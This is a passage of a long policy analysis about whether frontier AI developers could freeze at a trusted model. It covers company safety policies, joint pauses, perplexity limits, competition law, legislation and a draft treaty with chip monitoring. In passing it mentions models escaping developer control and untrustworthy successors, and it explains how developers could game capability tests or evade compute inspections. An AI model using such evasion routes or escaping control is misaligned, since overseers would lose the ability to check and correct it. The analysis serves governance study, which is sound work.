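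| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | Anthropic has matched them, as far as it can tell |
| General improvement | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | None stated |

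The duty in the lead scenario is what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. It could keep Anthropic on a trusted model only until a rival came close. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed a year to make its safety argument, it could proceed after three months with the argument unfinished. The standards of proof also favour release, because the duty begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead but ends when Anthropic stops believing it has one.

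The same clause would be more useful in a joint freeze, though it gives other companies no reason to join one. If rivals had verifiably stopped, Anthropic would keep its lead and have clear evidence that none of them would soon build a highly capable model. It would then have to delay its next model until it could show that the model was safe.

In the scenario with careful competitors, Anthropic needs strong evidence about every one of them, so a single careless company cancels the duty to delay. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to make the required argument, the chance that all five could make it would be about 33%. Even then, Anthropic would have to delay only until it caught up with them. It might have to stay at a trusted model if its competitors had reduced risk by freezing at highly capable models of their own, but the policy does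 not discuss this case.

The general improvement clause could not produce a freeze, because it does not require delay. It is better suited to inexpensive measures such as improved filters. Anthropic added in April that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, which allows a freeze but does not require one.

Anthropic may already have met part of the trigger. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

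On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of research. But Appendix A refers to a highly capable model that exists or is imminent, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means or when it expects them.

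Even if Anthropic accepts that such a model is imminent, the duty to delay probably does not apply, because neither scenario that requires delay is likely in a close race with little verification. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close, and Google was already reporting early signs of recursive self-improvement in September. Anthropic also has little way of knowing whether every competitor can make a strong safety argument.

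Anthropic can also change the appendix. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could remove an inconvenient duty without advance public notice and still follow its own rules.

### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

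OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allowed for changes in response to rivals in the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

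Outsiders can check OpenAI's trigger more easily than Anthropic's, because they can see a rival's release but not its unfinished model. However, both clauses only loosen a developer's duties, so neither could make it stay with a trusted model. The clauses could also trigger one another. If one company released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second might weaken its own safeguards, which would give a third a reason to do the same. OpenAI's extra conditions would slow this process, but little in Google DeepMind's wording would.

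Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In a second post on the policy, he wrote that many people had relied on these promises when they made important decisions. In October, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included the new policy in a list of the company's failings. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.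 Those decisions are evidence of good faith, but they don't address the complaint about the promise not to move ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewriting, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and writes that a voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. He wanted to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

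His strongest argument is that the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to pause for years, because he saw no other plausible way to build the required security in time. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the threshold, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. A freeze that depended on capability tests would create the same pressure, since the people running the tests would know that a bad result could stop their employer's main work.

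Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If those companies would earn more in a race than under a joint freeze, the situation is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because there is no shared outcome that everyone prefers. He does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He allows that a lone pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

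The original text gives each side some support. Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, so it did not break its own procedure. But it had also said it expected most changes to be incremental, and removing the central commitment was not. People who relied on that commitment had good reason to expect it to outlast ordinary competition, since developers were already competing when Anthropic made it.

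Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible warning, and a report that admits high risk but justifies release would attract less attention. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without copying Anthropic's new disclosures. However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that a company would not keep.

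Their conclusion is a reasonable judgement about candour, but it is a bad sign for a voluntary freeze. The company that had gone furthest in promising to stop decided that it could not stay bound by that promise, and it decided this before it had ever had to pause for long.

### Proposals for shared limits

Developers that won't commit to stopping alone might commit to stopping together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes coordinated pausing, a scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it, and the other developers are told so that they can pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the capability, find ways to control it, and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

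Coordinated pausing could lead to an unplanned freeze. Developers would keep selling the last models that had passed the tests, indefinitely if nobody found a way to meet the thresholds. But a developer that reports a failure stops its own work as well as its rivals', which gives it the same reason to avoid finding danger that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Someone other than the developer would therefore need to control the tests.

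In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. They wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The pause would also need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. They warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front.

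This offer requires little of Anthropic for now, because nobody has built the verification it depends on. It is also a forecast ("we expect") about a temporary pause rather than a promise to freeze development. Such offers could still be useful. If every frontier developer made the same one, the remaining task would be to build an inspection system they all accepted, and no company would have to stop first.

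This approach has broad support within the companies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not promise to slow down. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. One OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, went further and said that developers must coordinate a slowdown to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

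### Perplexity as a shared measure

A joint limit needs a measure of capability that every developer can use. OpenAI's leaders favour one that Pachocki suggested, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that really came next, then

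perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125 to four tokens, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

In an essay for OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. At the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and say that its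 September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Perplexity has an advantage as a trigger because a developer can measure it throughout pretraining and stop before the model is finished. Comparing it across companies is harder. They would have to test their models on the same text, which none of them had used in training, and allow for differences in how the models split it into tokens. If two models predict a whole passage equally well but one splits it into half as many tokens, that model will have a perplexity of 16 when the other has a perplexity of 4.

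Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially serious for a freeze, because a limit on perplexity alone would let developers keep changing the trusted model through reinforcement learning.

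A developer could also game the test easily by making its model's probabilities less confident without changing which token the model ranks first. If the developer lowered the probability of each correct token from 0.9 to 0.6, perplexity would rise from about 1.1 to 1.7. An inspector could prevent this by running the test on the original weights, but would need access to them.

Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to a series of checkpoints than to a freeze. It could hold developers at a trusted model until they demonstrated adequate safeguards for the next one. But in the essay they give no numerical limit, name no body to judge the safeguards, and expect the limits to rise as safety techniques improve. They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same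 commitment.

### Why competition law may forbid a joint freeze

Rivals who agree to withhold products may break the law even if their motive is safety. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition. But they normally condemn certain agreements, including those to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

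An appeal to safety might not help even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But to find out, companies would have to risk years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and separate suits by state attorneys general.

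If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but developers have little assurance that the others will stop. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. Developers could instead sign separate contracts with a common auditor that runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A pause works because of features such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, but a prosecutor would use those same features to prove an agreement.

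A freeze would probably be harder to defend than a pause, because it has no set end and could make the participants richer. In the earlier worked example, a joint freeze tripled a developer's profit over two years, mostly by removing the cost of building successors. Customers would lose the better models that competition would have brought them. A cartel has the same effects, so a judge could not easily tell a freeze from a cartel by looking at the companies' accounts.

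The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidance could clarify when the agencies would weigh the benefits of a pause, though it would not bind state attorneys general. Felstead thinks a legal duty to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

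### What a commitment would need

A commitment could hold a developer at a trusted model only if outsiders could observe its trigger. The start of a pretraining run above a stated size, or any further training of the trusted model's weights, would work better than a judgement that a model is "highly capable". Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in less than five months, and told investors in November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted August risk report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2. A company's decision to stop training should not depend on such a small difference in such an uncertain estimate.

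Outsiders would also have to check that training had stopped. Anthropic's current policy requires a public outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The company's trust can request a review of any risk report, but that review may be private. A separate annual review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its decisions were right. But Anthropic also plans to keep comprehensive records of all its critical AI development. An independent inspector who had access to those records and could confirm that they were complete could check for forbidden training without publishing how capable the models were.

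Breaking the commitment would have to carry a heavy penalty. Karnofsky argues that public goals already influence staff, because missing them would embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews. This pressure may be enough to get a better filter built, but it is a weak reason to give up the next flagship model. Critics protested when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, yet its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. A developer could instead deposit money that it would forfeit by resuming development. In the earlier game, a cheat gains 6 per period. If rivals need three periods to notice, the deposit would have to exceed 18, nearly two periods' profit under the freeze, to cancel the gain. It would have to be far larger if the cheat had a prospect of winning the race outright.

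Finally, the developers would need a rule for ending the freeze, and someone other than a developer to apply it. A company that judges its own safety argument will be under pressure to accept it, particularly if it has continued its research and knows how good the successor could be. The rule must also cover a breach by one participant. Releasing every developer from the freeze after any breach would make the threat of retaliation believable, but one small violation could then restart the race. A milder first response, such as a fine and a fixed period in which to stop, would be safer. A developer can write a clear trigger and an ending rule into its own policy, but a penalty that it has no power to cancel requires either a binding contract, which competition law may forbid, or a government to impose it.

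## Laws and international agreements that could enforce a freeze

A government can impose penalties that developers cannot cancel. It can also send inspectors to detect violations sooner, and restrain every company under its authority at once, which reduces the gain from resuming development. A statute would also avoid the competition-law problem. The laws that California, New York and the European Union have passed mainly require frontier developers to publish safety plans, manage risks and report accidents. They do not order developers to stop at their current models. Several American proposals would go further, and a draft treaty would ban large training runs worldwide.

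### What existing law can stop

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both pretraining and post-training. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published shortly before the signing, lists developers' main duties: they must publish their security policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue every eight minutes. The whistleblower rules might help expose a company that secretly broke a freeze, but the law would not punish the company for training a successor model.

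New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called both laws, and SB 315 in Illinois, transparency legislation. He wrote that Anthropic had favoured transparency when the exact form of the risks was unclear, and that it was now time for binding regulation.

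SB 53 offers one indirect route to a freeze. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so a promise in that framework to train no successor would be legally binding. The company could remove the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Few companies are likely to make such a promise voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a developer can promise less in the document that the state enforces.

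The European Union has stronger powers, mostly over what companies may sell. Its AI Act normally requires the developer of a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and development done before a model goes on the market.

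The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, applies earlier in a model's development. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which could stop a successor during training. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and any successor that met them could go ahead.

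The US government has already used export controls to shut off frontier models. Access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 and resumed on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The controls removed access to existing models without stopping work on new ones, whereas a freeze would do the opposite.

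### Three American proposals

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asks Congress for a law that includes risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and limits on the pace of progress, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was much narrower, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence permanently, as they outline in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

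| | Amodei's principles | Anthropic's draft bill | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training, internal use and release of models that fail safety requirements | Release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | All advanced development until rules exist, and superintelligence for good |
| Who checks | Government agencies or licensed private evaluators | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | A new federal department |
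| What happens on breach | The regulator blocks the model | A federal judge can suspend the model | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
| Main incentive it changes | Detection lag and gain from resuming | Gain from releasing a plainly dangerous model | Penalty |

In June, Amodei wanted the government to have powers like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, so that it could block or reverse a model's release. By November he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and stop any model that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, notes that the agency would not have to prove an imminent danger. Amodei suggests CAISSI, a body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the agency.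 He prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power but proposes no figures.

Such a law could cause an unplanned freeze. If no developer could meet the safety requirements for the next level, every American company would have to stay with its last approved model. None would lose customers to an American rival's newer model, so each would gain less by resuming development. But the regulator would face heavy pressure to relax the requirements, and foreign developers could continue developing new models.

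Embedded evaluators, who would have much the same access as employees, would shorten the time it takes to detect cheating. In the earlier game, a developer that was behind would cheat if its rival needed two months to notice. Evaluators inside the company might notice a forbidden run in days, unless the company had hidden it elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit such evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

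### Why a waiting period slows replacement without freezing it

Amodei also wants a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day rule. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

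A simple model shows what the wait would do. Suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the ability of the best model it may use. Without a wait, ability doubles every D₀ days. With a wait of w days, the model doing the research is w days behind the newest one. If ability now doubles every D days, the newest model is 2^(w/D) times as able as the one doing the research, so progress is slower by that factor:

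D = D₀ × 2^(w/D)

| Doubling time with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 405 days | 423 days |
| 60 days | 94 days | 107 days |
| 7 days | 29 days | 37 days |

Like a control rod, the wait has little effect on slow progress but a large one on a runaway acceleration. It never stops progress, because researchers can always use an older model to build the next one. Its effect would be smaller while people still did part of the research.

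The developer could also sell the new model during the wait, so it would keep most of its commercial reason to replace the old one. The wait mainly reduces the chance that a small lead becomes decisive, which makes a freeze easier to sustain in the repeated game. But a company could avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into steps, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026).

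### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government far less power than Amodei's essay asks for. Officials could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that the list of dangers leaves out AI-powered fraud, among other harms.

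The bill would be nearly useless for enforcing a freeze because it requires an imminent risk. People who want a freeze fear that a successor model will be untrustworthy or will help build another untrustworthy model. Officials could seldom prove that such a danger was imminent while the model was still in training. The bill also puts the burden of proof on the government to justify stopping, whereas Amodei's thresholds require the developer to show that it may continue.

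An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. That deadline is short, but evaluators would visit only periodically. The developer could also pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, so an evaluator who hoped to be hired again might still hesitate to report a client.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Amodei writes in his essay that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

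Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. He was much harsher after Amodei's essay. In a post reproduced by Common Dreams, he praised the essay but noted that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which attempted none of what the essay describes. He proposed writing the strong bill to test whether Anthropic would support it. The test seems fair, since Amodei has promised to make passing such laws one of his top priorities as chief executive.

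### The bill to ban superintelligence

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September comes closest to a legal freeze. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Because the pause has no end date, it could last for years if Congress was slow to fund the department or the department could not agree on rules.

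Casar also wants to stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans, according to a statement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That would go well beyond a waiting period, which only delays use of the newest model.

Prison sentences would change executives' incentives in a way that fines do not. A company can pay a fine out of the profits from a successful model, at its shareholders' expense, but executives would have to serve prison sentences themselves. The threat still depends on detecting violations, so the new department, which would monitor frontier systems at every stage of development, would need enough technical staff to recognise a forbidden training run.

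The ban on superintelligence could conflict with a freeze, depending on how the department read it. The sponsors' summary applies the ban to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some frontier models arguably fit that description already. The bill forbids deploying superintelligence and has the department supervise its destruction, so a broad reading could take away the model that a freeze was meant to keep. Stan describes the test more narrowly, as beating human performance in most domains. A law meant to preserve a trusted model would have to exempt it explicitly.

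Before the November midterm elections, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a separate moratorium on AI data centres. It would slow the growth in computing power that, in Gan's model, makes a secret restart faster each year, but it would not by itself prevent anyone from training on existing chips.

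### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely.

Only the argument about authoritarian states depends on who else stops. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Amodei as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. It also reports that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. If Amodei would still oppose it, he has to justify that by AI's benefits and his confidence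 in safety. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay for that confidence, or for why Anthropic would notice in time if it was wrong.

Casar responded to the essay by saying that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticized judging models one by one. They argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could help companies justify continuing dangerous development.

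If Westover and Sheffield are right, a regulator with the power to block training must either approve models on weak evidence or refuse to approve any until the science improves, which would in practice be a freeze. The effect of Amodei's law would therefore depend heavily on what it required the agency to do when test results were inconclusive, as Anthropic's own results on biological weapons have been.

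### Whether such rules protect incumbents

Other critics think Amodei's rules would do too much, and for the wrong reason. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker that rules only companies with many lawyers can satisfy would let established developers shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials with the power to stop a model. Hot Air makes a similar charge and claims that the outside organisations able to audit frontier developers have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

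The most concrete evidence for the charge is the training compute threshold in the draft bill. A critic quoted by Hot Air says the draft defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, while today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. A threshold at 1% of the frontier would impose the same paperwork on companies with far less money to pay for it. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that the rules he supports fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies.

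His capability thresholds might instead stop the leader first and let companies behind it catch up, so the leader would lose much of its advantage over its established rivals. But the leader and those rivals would all be safer from a newcomer with a better model. A freeze would protect incumbents even more, since it would stop all of them at once and keep newcomers from passing them.

This is a real drawback of restraint, but a company's self-interest does not show that a safety rule is unnecessary. Legislators could reduce the drawback by setting the computing threshold near the current frontier and having government staff do the testing rather than private organisations with ties to developers.

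### A treaty to limit training

American legislation would not bind developers in other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft therefore aims for worldwide membership, with a council on which the United States and China would each have a veto.

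The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training, which includes any further training of models that existed before the agreement. People could keep using those models. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

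Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by tracking chips. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. There, inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls on the chips. Governments would also look for hidden facilities using supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

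A country that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, other members could disrupt its project by other means. The draft acts on all three incentives. Monitoring shortens the detection lag, sanctions add a penalty, and a limit on everyone reduces the pressure to resume. Threatening to disrupt a project risks conflict, especially if the offender is a nuclear power.

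A freeze is hard to enforce because the chips that run the trusted model can also train its successor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could exploit this to break out of the agreement quickly. If members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but nobody could use existing models at close to today's scale. The draft lets members keep their chips and relies on inspection.

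### Better algorithms

Inspectors should find a frontier pretraining run easier to catch than other violations, because a project of that size would be difficult to hide. At half its maximum speed, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A secret run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 260,000 H100s to finish in that time, at a cost of about $8 billion at 2025 prices.

Better algorithms would gradually make it easier for a secret project to match today's frontier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The table shows how many H100s a secret project would need to match today's frontier in 90 days at that rate, and at half that rate.

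| Years into the agreement | Threefold improvement a year | 1.5-fold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| 3 | 9,600 | 77,000 |
| 6 | 360 | 23,000 |

At the faster rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would match today's frontier in a little over six years. The draft therefore also restricts research on frontier AI methods. Its drafters regret this but see no alternative. A single discovery can also undo years of planning, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years of progress. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

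The draft agreement would still let people run existing models, which could help find better algorithms. Interviews with researchers won't reveal what AI agents are working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. In November 2026, METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research, so an agreement signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

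### Post-training, open weights and distillation

Post-training needs much less computing power than pretraining, so it is harder to police. Anyone could own 16 H100s without monitoring. Running at half speed, these chips could perform 10²³ operations in about five months if the model fitted on them, though they would need about four years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴. A developer could also split a large post-training run into many small ones, so inspectors would have to add up all the training a model had ever received.

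Even 10²³ operations of training, a ten-thousandth of what today's frontier models take, might significantly change a trusted model. A treaty meant to keep such a model unchanged would need a much lower limit for it, with exceptions for safety repairs that inspectors approved in advance.

A treaty could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but it could make the largest ones harder to use secretly. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 needed at least 64 chips, so if each was at least as powerful as an H100, only a monitored facility could host it. People could still run smaller models elsewhere and improve them gradually, and better algorithms would reduce the compute each improvement needed. The harm would be limited if these models were much less capable than the trusted model when the freeze began, which is an argument for acting before stronger weights become public.

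Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, would also continue during a freeze unless someone prevented it. A rival could collect the trusted model's answers to customers' questions. Imitation alone would not normally make a model better than the one it copies, so distillation mainly helps developers that are behind. It could still weaken the treaty, because a training run below 10²⁴ operations could produce a better model than the drafters expected. Once several developers had caught up, each would also have less time to respond if another resumed training.

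Inspectors could forbid distillation in monitored runs by leaving it off the list of approved techniques, but the draft does not monitor runs below 10²² operations. Sellers of frontier models could also look for customers who collect answers in bulk. Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation as part of his policy towards China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters has reported that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

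### Building an off switch first

Governments that are not ready to halt frontier AI development could build the means now and use them later. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, call this an "off switch," meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment across borders. At a minimum, governments would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and have the authority to shut down a training run.

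The draft treaty includes a gradual version of the same idea that begins with transparency and confidence-building between countries. This is easier to accept than an immediate freeze because no company has to withdraw a product or give up its successor while the system is being built. It would also provide the verification that Anthropic's June offer to slow down alongside its rivals depends on.

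Governments would still have to decide when to use an off switch, and every new model would give its owners another reason to wait. The switch would also become less useful unless it was regularly maintained, as chips spread and algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before a catastrophically dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would have to control every copy of it as well as new training. Some countries would also fear that the switch might be used against them. Giving two rival powers joint control, with a veto each, would reduce that fear but could leave them unable to act in an emergency.

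### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

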